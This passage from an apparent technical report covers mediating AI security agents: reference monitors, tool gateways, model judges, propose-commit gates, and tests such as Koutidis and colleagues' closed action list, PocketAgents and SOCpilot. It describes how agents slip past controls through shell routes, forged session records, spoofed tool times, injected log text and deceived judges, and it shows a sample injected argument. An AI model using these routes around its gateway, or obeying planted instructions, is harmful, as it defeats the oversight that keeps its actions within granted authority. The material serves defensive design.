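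Lost replies cause a similar problem. If the identity system doesn't answer in time, the agent can't tell whether its request to disable the account succeeded. The usual solution is to give every attempt at the operation the same identifier, so that the receiving system recognises a repeat. But after a timeout an agent may change its plan, use a different tool or split the request in two, and the new attempt may not carry the old identifier. It would be safer for software outside the agent to derive the identifier from the grant, for example from the case number, the action and the account. The reservation should count as used until the identity system confirms what happened.

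### Stopping an agent and cancelling its credentials

Suppose the finance employee's call comes at 09:20, before anyone has disabled her account, and the analyst withdraws the grant. Stopping the agent ends its decisions, while cancelling its credentials makes other systems refuse its requests. What either achieves depends on how far the work has got:

| Situation at 09:20 | Effect of stopping the agent | Effect of cancelling its credentials | What else the analyst may have to do |
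|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is still planning | It makes no request | Other systems refuse any request | Nothing |
| A sub-agent is working with its own token | None, unless the stop also reaches the sub-agent | None, unless the cancellation covers tokens derived from the first | Find and stop the sub-agent |
| The identity system has accepted a request but not yet carried it out | None | Usually none | Cancel the request in the identity system |
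| The identity system has disabled the account | None | None | Re-enable the account |
| The agent has copied mail into the case notes | None | None | Restrict or delete the notes |

OpenAI advises companies that suspend an agent to stop issuing new credentials, end its tasks and sessions, and notify the systems it uses. They should then verify that earlier credentials and delegated work are under control. Notification is important for tokens that a system can check on its own. If the identity system checks only the signature and expiry time, it will accept the 09:00 token until 10:00, 40 minutes after the analyst withdrew the grant. A shorter token lifetime reduces this gap, but the agent must renew its token more often.

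Overlapping permissions can also preserve access after one of them is removed. In AC4A, removing the permission for one resource has no effect if a broader permission still covers it, and Sharma and Grossman leave it to users to notice. Sometimes continued access is correct. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains. A mail reader working on two cases should be able to continue with the second after an analyst closes the first, but it no longer has a reason to open the finance employee's mailbox.

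If the outcome of a request is unknown when the company stops the agent and cancels its credentials, someone still has to check the account in the identity system. Cancelling the credentials prevents another attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. If the account is disabled, an analyst can re-enable it within seconds, but the finance employee has still lost the time she was locked out. Disclosure is harder to repair, because people who have read a passage in the case notes still know what it said after it is deleted.

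## The mediating layer between agent and system

The analyst's approval can be used once, on one account, until 10:00, but those limits have no effect unless software refuses requests that exceed them. The agent can't enforce them itself, because a message that misleads it about the intruder can also mislead it about its limits. The company therefore needs a mediating layer, which is software outside the agent that receives its requests and decides whether each may reach the target system.

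### The reference monitor

Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) set out the requirements for such a layer. The US Air Force had asked a panel of experts how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel's report assumes that the attacker may be a legitimate user who writes and runs his own programs. It proposes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that does the checking must resist tampering, run every time, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

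Anderson shows how GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read input or write output, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off. The operating system could not itself qualify as the checker, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. In Anderson's view, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements.

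The second requirement is that the system must check every access to every object, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The requirement also covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they are skeptical of systems that save time by reusing the results of earlier checks. A gateway that reused a result from 09:00 would not reflect the finance employee's change to administrator at 09:20, and neither would a token issued at 09:00.

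An agent makes complete mediation harder because it can look for another way to get the same effect. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three coding agents that run on a developer's computer, and found that the access checks sat in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused could still go through the shell. Complete mediation also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. When the researchers added a forged record to a saved session and resumed it, all three agents loaded the record as a message from the user.

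Tamper resistance has to cover both a check's code and the facts the check relies on. The same three agents accepted the time a tool reported. If the company's agent enforced the 10:00 limit, a manipulated tool could keep the grant active past 10:00 by reporting that it was still 09:30.

Li and colleagues conclude that rules written into an agent's prompt meet none of the three requirements. They tested whether a boundary exists, not how often attackers get past it. Their coding agent, which has its user's full authority, is also harder to confine than the company's agent, which has a few tools and no shell. Anderson similarly thought that even the insecure computers of 1972 could run a reasonably secure query system if its users could only submit queries. An agent with a fixed set of tools is like those users, while an agent with a shell is like a programmer.

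### One request, step by step

A tool gateway is a mediating layer for tool calls. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for finding and using tools. *Mandato* (2026) describes a gateway that works as an MCP proxy. The agent connects to the proxy as if it were the tool server, and the proxy connects to the real server, so a company doesn't have to modify the agent or the server.

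Suppose the agent concludes at 09:12 that an intruder is in the finance employee's account. It submits a request with the action "disable", the account number 20418, the case number and a reason. The executor, the conventional program that disables accounts for the agent, is now part of the gateway.

The gateway holds the request before it takes effect. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that projects the system's state after the call and checks that state against the policy. The monitor then either discards the projection or lets the call run. In the projected state here, account 20418 is disabled and the grant has no uses left.

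Next, the gateway identifies the agent, task and person behind the request. It can't rely on the model's output for any of these. The task token that OpenAI recommends carries this information, but an ordinary MCP login may not. MCP's specification now includes a version of OAuth, which *AIP* (2026) considers the simpler and more mature option when one program connects directly to another. However, an OAuth token doesn't record delegation, so if the main agent passes the job to a sub-agent, the gateway can identify the sub-agent but not who gave it the authority.

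The policy decision comes next. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the monitor turns the request into a structured description of the action, its arguments, the authenticated principal and relevant earlier events. It passes this description to a policy engine, which checks whether any rule blocks the action. For the finance employee's account, the engine compares the account number and the time with the grant, checks whether she is an administrator at that moment, and reserves the grant's single use. Without the advance approval, the request would have to wait for an analyst. *Mandato* holds such calls and shows the reviewer the concrete action next to the clause that triggered the review, which is easier to judge than raw data.

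In *aiAuthZ*, the agent refers to a secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway substitutes the real secret only after it has authorised the call. The agent never sees the token for the identity system, so a planted message can't make the agent reveal it.

The identity system then makes its own check. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) assigns the gateway the check on whether an identity may reach a tool, and leaves the target system to check whether that identity may access particular data. The gateway therefore doesn't need a copy of the rules for every mailbox and account. This division is too coarse for a grant as narrow as the analyst's, because the identity system may have no way to limit access to a single use of one account. In that case, the gateway must check the account as well.

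The last component is the log, which OpenAI says should record at least the person who started the work, the agent and task, the relevant policy, the action and its destination, any approvals and decisions, and the result. The gateway should write the entry, because an agent that keeps its own audit log can leave things out. In *Bounded Agents*, a gateway that can't reach its evidence store refuses the action. The log also needs an entry for the identity system's reply, since a log that ends with "allowed" doesn't show whether the account was disabled.

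When a gateway refuses a request, the company has to choose how much to tell the agent. An explanation helps the agent find a permitted alternative, but an answer such as "account 31007 belongs to an administrator" leaks information. *Causality Laundering* (2026) studies such leaks. The company could send the agent a brief refusal and record the full reason in the log, where operators can see which control blocked the task.

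### Who decides and who enforces

Many of these designs use one component to decide whether to allow a request and another to enforce that decision. XACML, a standard language for access policies, calls them the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. The enforcement point intercepts the request, queries the decision point and carries out its decision. The decision point holds or looks up the rules and never accesses the target system.

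Separating the enforcement point from the decision point helps meet the requirement that the mechanism be testable. *Mandato* keeps its enforcement point minimal and leaves the decision point to check stored grants, withdrawn grants and counters. Several enforcement points can also share one decision point, so if an analyst withdraws the grant at 09:20, she changes one record, and the gateways for the identity system and the EDR tool both refuse the next request.

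When the decision point is separate from the enforcement point, the enforcement point must also handle answers other than yes and no. XACML allows two: "not applicable", when no rule covers the request, and "indeterminate", when the decision point could not evaluate a rule. The enforcement point should refuse in both cases, following Saltzer and Schroeder, who argue that a mistake in a list of permitted actions tends to show up quickly because it blocks legitimate work and somebody complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

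The enforcement point must also carry out exactly the request that the decision point approved. If the agent identified the account by its login name, and an administrator reassigned that name between the decision and the action, the gateway would disable a different person's account on a valid approval. ZTAC, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, identifies the actual object before the decision and checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object.

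A language model can take part in this process as long as it doesn't make the final decision. In *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a model may propose an action or even a change to the policy, but a separate component decides whether to grant the authority to act.

### Where a check can sit

The company could check the request in the agent's own software, at a gateway, in the operating system and network, or at the identity system. Each place gives a different view of what the agent is doing.

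| Place of the check | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The conversation, the plan and the tool calls that the framework makes | Effects that the agent gets through a shell or third-party code |
| Tool gateway or MCP proxy | The agent, task, tool and arguments of each call sent through it | Calls by another route, and what a tool does after accepting a call |
| Operating system and network | Files, processes and connections on the agent's machine | Often the meaning and purpose of a request |
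| Target system | Every request, whatever its route, and the current state of the account | The task, what the agent has read and what it does in other systems |

Checks in the agent's own software have the most context but are the easiest to bypass. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a gate that developers can place where a framework makes its tool calls, and a program that searches the code for calls that avoid the gate. The search misses calls that the software builds at runtime and calls inside third-party components. It makes accidental bypasses less likely, but it can't stop an agent that is trying to bypass the gate.

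Controls in the operating system and network are harder to bypass but have less information about what the agent is doing. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) runs on the host and examines everything that goes in or out. It can only approximate where information came from, and nobody can specify in advance everything the user intends. A monitor that must either allow or block each action will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. *Kairos* reduces this problem by delaying the decision. It stages file changes until it can check them together, and holds back messages to outsiders because nobody can undo them once they are sent.

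Choosing the level at which a rule applies is a separate problem. An agent that works through a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks isn't a useful way to control access to accounts. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which instead checks the web requests that the clicks produce, since these show what the action does. For account 20418, the request would contain the account number and the change, whichever button the agent had pressed.

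OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For disabling an account, that favours putting the control in the identity system, which receives every request and can check whether the employee is an administrator. But the identity system has no record that the agent read an outsider's email two minutes earlier, or that another system has just used up the same grant. The company needs the gateway to check those conditions, and the identity system to check requests that never went through the gateway.

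### How a correct policy gets lost in translation

Every component can work correctly and the agent can still exceed its grant. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The policy records the recipient and content correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail without restricting either. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would deliver any message to anyone.

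They express the requirement as a condition:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules the company uses to implement it. E(M(P)) is every effect those controls would allow. The function α translates these effects from technical operations into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy allows. Anything the finished system would let the agent do must be something the approver agreed to.

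In the running example, P allows the executor to disable account 20418 once, before 10:00, unless its owner is an administrator. Suppose the identity system has no permission that narrow, so the company issues a token with the closest one, general user administration. That permission lets its holder create, edit and disable accounts and reset passwords.

| Effect | Approved policy | Token alone | Token used only by a gateway that checks the grant |
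|---|---|---|---|
| Disable account 20418 at 09:12 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disable account 20418 again at 09:40 | Forbidden | Allowed | Refused |
| Disable the chief executive's account | Forbidden | Allowed | Refused |
| Reset the finance employee's password | Forbidden | Allowed | Refused |
| Create a new account | Forbidden | Allowed | Refused |

With the token alone, E(M(P)) contains four effects from the table that lie outside ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails. The last column satisfies it because M(P) now also includes the gateway's rules, but this holds only while nothing except the gateway can use the token. If the identity system could issue a token for account 20418 alone, a thief who stole it from the gateway could not use it on the chief executive's account. The company should prefer the narrower token wherever the target system offers one.

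The second row shows why the condition sometimes has to cover sequences of actions. Disabling the account once is in ⟦P⟧, but disabling it twice is not. The two requests look identical, so only the history distinguishes them.

The translation α can also be wrong. For example, a tool might accept either an account or a group, and the check might read "finance" as the name of one account when the tool would disable the whole department. The condition would appear to hold, but dozens of people would lose access. To be safe, α has to count every account that the request might affect. Zhou and Zhang note that software can verify the condition if α does this, if the policy and the effects are expressed in a sufficiently simple logic, and if the agent has no way to act without being checked.

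They also suggest effect contracts, which state explicitly what a tool may read, send and change. A contract for disabling an account might mention that doing so also ends the employee's open sessions. If a contract leaves out an effect, the check can miss unauthorised behaviour, and if it lists effects that never occur, the check may block permitted work. Contracts also go out of date. An updated tool might start copying account details to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. The company would then have to review the grant even though the agent's requests had not changed.

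The condition protects against excess authority but doesn't require the gateway to be useful. Even a gateway that refuses every request would satisfy it, so the company has to test usefulness separately.

### Fixed rules and model judges

Fixed rules can check everything in the analyst's grant, such as whether the account number is 20418. Deciding whether the new mailbox rule is good evidence of an intruder takes judgement, and some gateways use a second language model as a judge to assess the evidence. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which studies judges for agents that do offensive security testing, notes that language models can assess qualities of an agent's behaviour that are hard to check mechanically.

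*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents in security operations whose permissions let them act on resources that nobody has delegated to them. As one defence, a small model judged each proposed call, given the name of the calling agent and a list of who had been delegated what. It missed no violations and, by the study's main definition, blocked no legitimate calls. However, a fixed rule could do the same job because the list contained the answer, and the study used such a rule as its other defence.

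*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a much worse result. Claude Opus 5, working from a prompt alone, stopped only 1 of 30 legitimate requests but permitted 53 of 59 attempts to bypass the controls. A design built around a fixed-rule gate reduced successful attacks to 7.7%, but it also refused about 11% of legitimate requests. A sandbox behind the gate contributed substantially to the reduction. The two experiments used different cases, so the figures indicate the direction of the difference but not its exact size. They do suggest that a judge's success on one set of cases is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

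The judges in that study cost an average of $0.22 per attempted decision, with costs varying roughly 400-fold, while the fixed rules used no model. If the company's agent made 50 calls for each of 20 alerts a day, judging every call at the average price would cost 50 × 20 × $0.22 = $220 a day.

Some violations don't appear in any single action. For example, an agent might send a routine notice at nine o'clock if a confidential email mentions a merger, and at ten if it doesn't. Either notice looks harmless, but an outsider who knows the pattern can tell from the time whether the email mentions a merger. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) tested nine models on leaks that become visible only when two runs are compared. When the models judged individual actions, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials, and the ninth intervened in three. When shown both runs, eight recognised the leak every time, and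 one did so in 17 trials. The models missed the leaks as gateways because they saw only one action at a time, and a fixed rule that checks each call separately would miss them too.

Giving the judge more context makes it easier to deceive. The judge may need the agent's plan and the text of the mailbox rule to decide whether the request makes sense, but the intruder wrote the rule and may have influenced the plan. *ScopeJudge* warns that even the agent's reasoning could be untrustworthy, and Li and colleagues found a model-based permission monitor that received text the agent controlled.

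A judge alone is therefore not a security boundary. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. As with false log entries, an attacker can keep trying, and can also search for wording that works. OpenAI likewise says that a review model can detect ambiguity and recommend human review, but should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

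A judge should be able to object to a request but never to permit one. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* already combines its fixed rules this way, passing a request through several layers of checks and stopping it if any check fails. If the company added a judge as one more layer, an intruder who deceived the judge would gain nothing beyond what the rules already allow. The intruder might instead persuade the judge to object to a legitimate containment request, so an objection should send the request to an analyst rather than end it. According to IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Meghan Hollis of the research firm Gartner sees value in "guardian agents" that use both kinds of evaluation.

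### Side routes around the gateway

A gateway controls only the requests that reach it. If the company installs one but leaves the agent's old service-account token valid, the agent, or anyone who steals the token, can still use it to reach the identity system directly. Papers that claim complete mediation often rely on the surrounding network to provide it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* explicitly lists the absence of alternative paths as an assumption about the deployment.

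One of the two main ways to make the assumption true is to confine the agent. *aiAuthZ* can place the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, and *Stop Means Stop* tests both a similar restriction and interception in the core of the operating system. Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix told IT Brew that his agents may communicate only on "very specific ports to a very specific target".

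The other way is to make the target systems refuse connections from anything but the mediating layer. The tool servers behind *Mandato*'s proxy accept connections only from the proxy's cryptographic identity. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies the same rule to changes in cloud systems, which reject any credential but the broker's. This protects against a stolen token better than the network restriction does, because it works even when the token is used from a computer the company doesn't control. The network restriction is still useful for an agent that might send data to an outside service.

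Anderson's panel thought that adding security to a finished system rarely works, so it would have been sceptical of the whole approach. It also observed that friendly attackers can find flaws but can't prove that none remain. The company can ask an engineer to try to disable a test account from the agent's machine without using the gateway. This could reveal a way around the gateway, but a failed attempt would rule out only the routes she tried.

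### The gateway as a point of failure

Moving credentials from the agents to a shared gateway puts them all in one place. If ten agents use the gateway, an attacker who breaks into it gets the access of all ten. The theft of Drift customers' tokens shows that such a collection is valuable to attackers, although Drift was a sales tool and not a policy gateway.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommend minimizing the mechanisms that all users share and depend on, partly because each one has to satisfy every user. The company could follow this advice by running one gateway for reading evidence and another for containment. The evidence gateway would handle far more traffic and hostile text, but an attacker who broke into it couldn't use it to disable accounts. Separating the credential broker from the component that reads requests would similarly limit the damage from a break-in. Short-lived tokens are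 also less useful if stolen.

When a component fails, the gateway should refuse all requests by default, provided that analysts have another way to disable accounts and isolate laptops under their own logins. Refusal prevents the agent from containing an intruder until somebody repairs the fault, but letting everything through would give an intruder a good reason to make the gateway fail, perhaps by flooding it with requests. The agent must not have access to the analysts' emergency route, or it could use that route to bypass the gateway.

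The delay depends on the type of check. Comparing an account number with a grant should add little to an investigation that takes a minute. A judge adds the time of another model call. An approval can take as long as an analyst needs to notice the request, so the company may want to rely on advance approval during an attack.

### Standards for agent authorisation

Different vendors supply the parts of this layer, so they need a common way to describe agents, tasks and grants. Zhou and Zhang note that MCP's authorisation specification and the Agent-to-Agent protocol standardise broad scopes of access and the login between two endpoints. Neither covers a limit such as allowing an agent to access one account, once, before 10:00.

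OpenAI lists two efforts that may help close the gap. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation run an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and the center has published an analysis of responses to its questions about agent security. Kasselman and colleagues have submitted a draft called "AI Agent Authentication and Authorization" to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is an individual proposal and a work in progress, not an IETF standard. For now, a company that buys its agent, gateway and identity system from three vendors has to check for itself that a limit set in one still applies in the others.

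## Agents that propose and systems that act: three tested designs

The finance employee's company lets its agent submit a request to disable an account, and a conventional program disables the account only after an analyst approves the request. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) call this kind of design a propose-commit split in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. The model drafts a change, which takes effect only if it passes a gate that the model can't influence. Their survey covers agents that run networks and IT services, where a bad change can cut off thousands of users.

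*When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, a May 2026 Help Net Security news article about an earlier version of the survey, describes the model's draft as a diff, an exact list of what would change. A gate can check a specific change such as "disable account 20418" against a rule, which it can't do with an instruction like "deal with the compromised account".

Bilal and colleagues write the gate as a function of the proposed action a and the evidence E, which is the record of the agent's tool calls and their results:

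g(a, E) = 1 only if Π(a) = 1, I(x ⊕ a) = 1 and Integrity(E) = 1

Π(a) is 1 if the company's policy permits the action. x ⊕ a is the state of the system after the change, and I is 1 if that state meets every condition that must always hold. Integrity(E) is 1 if the evidence comes from known sources and is consistent. For the finance employee's account, the policy might permit disabling any account that isn't an administrator's. One condition might be that at least two analysts can still log in. The integrity check might compare the identity system's record of the suspicious login with the mail system's.

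Each part of the gate has limits. Two sources can agree and both be wrong, for instance because an intruder wrote to both. The gate can't detect a problem that its rules don't describe, and it may rely on stale evidence or contain bugs. The model can't change the rules, but it writes the proposal and chooses which evidence to collect, so a misled agent affects what the gate evaluates.

Such a gate suits networks because engineers can often calculate from a proposed configuration whether traffic will still reach its destination, and existing tools do this before a change goes live. Engineers cannot calculate in the same way whether an intruder is in the finance employee's account.

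There is little evidence for the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. Among 185 sources, Bilal and colleagues found 13 evaluated systems in which a language model does operational work. Eight only read data. The other five drafted changes or made limited ones, but none was tested on the full sequence.

Three 2026 studies of security work test parts of that sequence. Koutidis and colleagues built a system that converts a model's choice from a fixed list into a command. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior let agents block network connections in a simulated company. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues compared models' plans for real incidents with a set of response rules.

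| Study | Did a model propose actions? | Did software check them? | Did any action take effect? | Did anyone test undoing one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koutidis and colleagues | Yes | Only in part, because no command left the system | No | No |
| PocketAgents | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a simulated network | No |
| SOCpilot | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### A closed list of actions

In Koutidis and colleagues' system, the agent reads an incident summary and a log excerpt, then returns an analysis and proposed actions. It must choose the actions from a closed list: block an internet address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a custom script. For each action, the model supplies only the argument, such as the address to block.

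A conventional program called the manager first checks that the action is on the list. It then compares the argument with a strict pattern, so that only text in the form of an internet address can follow "block". Next, it inserts the argument into a template that the developers wrote for the machine's operating system, because Linux, Windows and macOS use different firewall commands. Finally, it allows only certain programs to run and rejects characters that could start a second command.

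Suppose an intruder persuades the agent to block the address "198.51.100.7; delete all files". The text doesn't match the required pattern, so nothing runs. Without these checks, a careless system might paste the whole text into a command line and run both parts. The model never writes a command, so an intruder who misleads it can influence only which action it picks and which argument it supplies.

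The model still has wide latitude, because the list includes file deletion and custom scripts. Deleting a suspicious file can destroy evidence an investigator needs, whereas quarantining it stops the threat and lets an analyst restore the file later. The model can't write its own scripts because the manager supplies the templates, but a script can do anything its template allows. The permitted actions are more accurately described as a predefined set than as a safe set, which is what Koutidis and colleagues call them.

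The finance employee's company needs a shorter list of actions. Its agent can propose only disabling an account or isolating a laptop, and an analyst can reverse either.

### What the model chose from the list

Koutidis and colleagues staged three kinds of attack on a test system to see what the agent would propose. The attacks produced 54 alerts, and the agent proposed 41 actions in response.

| Attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Were they right? |
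|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords for a remote login | 26 | 36 | Yes, all blocked the attacker's address |
| Opening a remote shell, which lets an outsider run commands | 14 | 1 | Right action (kill a process), wrong target |
| Misusing a valid account | 14 | 4 | Wrong action: block an address instead of disabling the user |

Of the 41 proposals, 36 (88%) were right, but all 36 came from the password-guessing attack, in which the log lines plainly show the attacker's address. The other two attacks produced 28 alerts and five proposals, and all five had the wrong target or action. The agent ran on a fairly small open model with 14 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do better.

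Misuse of a valid account is closest to the finance employee's case. Blocking the intruder's current address would interrupt him, but he would still have her password and could log in from another address. An analyst who approved the block might think the incident was over.

The researchers believed the design limited the effects of both kinds of error. The wrong target for "kill a process" came from another field of the alert and didn't have the form of a process number, so the manager would have rejected it. The four wrong actions were at least on the list.

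The test does not fully support this claim. The researchers had set the system to require manual approval, and all 41 proposals were still waiting for it, so none reached a machine and the argument check never had to stop an outgoing command. The check would have caught the wrong process only because the argument had the wrong form. If the model had supplied the number of another running process, the check would have accepted it. The list permitted the four address blocks, so only a person could have stopped them.

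### Filtering what the model reads

The same system filters text before it reaches the model, using NeMo Guardrails, an existing toolkit for screening a language model's inputs and outputs. The filter uses a model to check whether the incoming text contains instructions meant for the agent. A log line that describes an attack should pass, since the agent has to read it, but a line instructing the agent to ignore its orders should not. After the agent's model answers, another model call checks the answer for personal data and internal details such as private network addresses.

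Koutidis and colleagues measured the filter's recall, the share of hostile text it caught, and compared it with the recall of the same model answering the question without the toolkit. They also tried a cheaper arrangement in which a small model reads everything first and passes only suspicious text to the full filter.

| Set-up | Hostile inputs caught, of 200 | Harmless log lines blocked, of 1,000 | Median delay |
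|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the filter | 50 (25.0%) | 0 | 0.31 seconds |
| Full filter | 189 (94.5%) | 1 | 14.14 seconds |
| Small model first | 116 (58.0%) | 0 | 0.18 seconds |

The full filter is slow because text that passes needs three model calls in a row: one to screen the input, one for the agent's own work and one to screen the answer. A fourteen-second wait would be unacceptable at a login screen but matters less in a SOC, where an analyst may take minutes to approve an action. The small model saves nearly all of that time but misses 84 of the 200 hostile inputs.

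The recall figure is limited evidence of protection because all 200 hostile inputs came from three public collections of jailbreak prompts, which people write to make chatbots produce harmful content. The researchers placed 150 of them in log formats and made 50 further versions disguised with techniques such as lookalike letters or encoded text. A request for harmful content stands out in a login record, whereas the false explanations that Pasquini and colleagues planted in telemetry read like ordinary diagnosis. The test does not show how many of those explanations the filter would catch. It also measured only whether the filter flagged a text, not whether the agent would have obeyed it.

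The false-alarm figure has a similar weakness. The 1,000 harmless inputs were lines from system logs, which rarely contain instructions. A finance employee's mailbox is full of instructions, such as "please pay this today", so the filter might block many more harmless messages there.

A simple program that searches for the disguises, without calling a model, caught all 50 disguised inputs and blocked no harmless lines. The perfect score isn't surprising, because the researchers had written the program to reverse exactly those four kinds of disguise. An attacker could use a fifth. Adding the program in front of the full filter required almost no computation and raised recall slightly, to 95.0%.

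### Reports that software can check

A closed list works only if software can identify the action the model has requested. PocketAgents therefore requires a typed report, with fixed fields that each hold a particular kind of value, such as a network address or a yes-or-no answer.

Each agent in PocketAgents consists of three files. The manifest specifies what kind of alert starts the agent, which actions it may request, which fields its report must contain and how many searches it may run. The second file is the prompt, which tells the model how to investigate. The third records facts about the network, such as which services normally run on it. If the software that enforces the limits already supports the actions a new agent needs, a company can add the agent by writing these three files, without changing that software. A reviewer can then read the manifest to see what the new agent may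 request.

An alert starts the agent, which searches the telemetry through a read-only interface and writes a report. The gate checks that the report is complete and in the right format, and that the manifest permits the requested action. If the report passes and confirms an attack, the action takes effect without human approval. The design also includes a check that every target in the report appears in the evidence the agent retrieved. In the experiment, Barbieri and colleagues ran this check only afterwards, on the recorded data, so it couldn't have stopped a wrong block.

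They tested two agents against an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware campaign. The simulated attacker scans the network, moves from machine to machine, sets up a channel for remote control and steals files. One agent looks for the remote-control channel and the other for the theft, and both can request only a network block. Each agent ran three times with each of three models, for a total of 18 trials.

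| Model | Attack contained | Report rejected | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All 18 trials | 13 | 4 | 1 |

In the 13 contained attacks, the block came 26 to 76 seconds after the agent's first prompt, and the attacker infected one machine and stole nothing. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

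The four rejections show a drawback of a strict gate. In each case the model analysed the data but ended without a valid report, so the gate did nothing and the attack succeeded. In one trial the model wrote eight reports along the way but included none in its final answer. The gate ignored the earlier reports because the agent might have revised its conclusions since. The rule is sensible, but a company that adopts it should send a rejected report straight to an analyst or let the agent try again.

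An intruder could stall the response to an incident by planting documents that make an agent repeatedly refuse its work, as in the attacks Bilal and colleagues describe. A propose-commit split doesn't protect against this, because the gate that stops harmful proposals can't supply a missing one.

All 13 blocks hit the attacker's remote-control channel. In one trial, that channel and a legitimate monitoring service used the same network address but different ports, the numbers that distinguish services on one machine. The agent named the right port, whereas blocking the whole address would also have cut off the company's monitoring.

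Barbieri and colleagues recorded no errors on targets, but every trial contained a real attack. Without harmless alerts, the results don't show how often these agents would block a backup or a software update. The trials also used a single attack scenario and left prompt injection out of scope. Barbieri and colleagues argue that a misled agent could still request only what its manifest allows. The design does impose that limit, but they did not test it by trying to mislead an agent.

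### Rules for a whole plan

Some mistakes appear only when actions are considered together. Restoring an infected laptop is normal, but restoring it before anyone has copied the evidence can destroy the traces of the attack. SOCpilot therefore checks a complete plan, which a model writes for an analyst to review. The model chooses from five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator passwords, block an outgoing connection, and restore a machine. A program called the verifier then applies three types of rule to the plan and repairs any violations.

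| Type of rule | Rule in the study | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory action | Isolate a machine if its commands match a clear sign of a remote shell | Insert the missing action |
| Order | Collect evidence before restoring a machine | Insert the missing step before the restoration |
| Approval | Don't restore or isolate a machine without approval | Remove the action or, in an alternative mode, leave it for a person to decide |

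Suppose a plan contains only one step, "restore the machine", which nobody has approved. The verifier first inserts "collect evidence" before the restoration, then removes the restoration because it lacks approval. The repaired plan contains only "collect evidence", and the verifier records both changes and the rules that required them.

The rules can also conflict. If a remote shell made isolation mandatory, the verifier would insert it, and the approval rule would then seem to require removing it. No incident in the study triggered the mandatory rule, so the study did not test this conflict.

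Barbieri and colleagues used 200 real incidents from the SOC of an unnamed financial organisation. Two models each wrote two plans per incident, one with the rules in the prompt and one without, which gave 800 plans. The same rules had opposite effects on the two models:

| Model | Plans that broke a rule, without the rules in the prompt | Plans that broke a rule, with the rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
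| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The improvement for GPT-5.2 was small, and the researchers treat it as borderline. The change for Claude was large, almost entirely because it proposed an unapproved restoration 173 times with the rules, compared with 65 times without them. The study doesn't establish why. Perhaps mentioning restoration in the rules drew the model's attention to it, or perhaps the model assumed that the analyst reading the plan would approve the restoration.

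If the second explanation is right, "violation" is a harsh word for what happened. The finance employee's company wants its agent to propose isolating a laptop before anyone has approved the isolation, because the proposal is how the agent asks for approval. SOCpilot's main setting would delete that proposal. Its alternative mode leaves the action in the plan for an analyst to decide, so it suits a propose-commit split better.

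Whatever the cause, a rule in the prompt that helps one model may harm another, so a company has to test each model and also enforce the rule in software. The study covers one organisation and one wording of the rules, so the effect could easily be larger or smaller elsewhere.

No plan contained an action from outside the five. The closed list did its job, and every violation was a poor choice within it.

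### How 466 removals left recall unchanged

The verifier removed 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations) from the 800 plans. Recall, defined in this study as the share of the analysts' recorded actions that the model's plan also contains, averaged between 74% and 81%, depending on the model and prompt. The removals did not lower recall in any plan, largely because of how the researchers measured it.

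Suppose the analysts in one incident collected evidence and isolated a machine, while the model proposed collecting evidence and restoring the machine. The plan contains one of the analysts' two actions, so its recall is 50%. If the verifier removes the restoration, recall is still 50%, because restoring the machine was not one of the analysts' actions.

Something similar seems to have happened throughout the study. The models proposed 431 restorations and 35 isolations that the analysts had not recorded for the same incident, and the verifier removed the same number of each. For restorations, no other result was possible, because the analysts recorded none in any of the 200 incidents.

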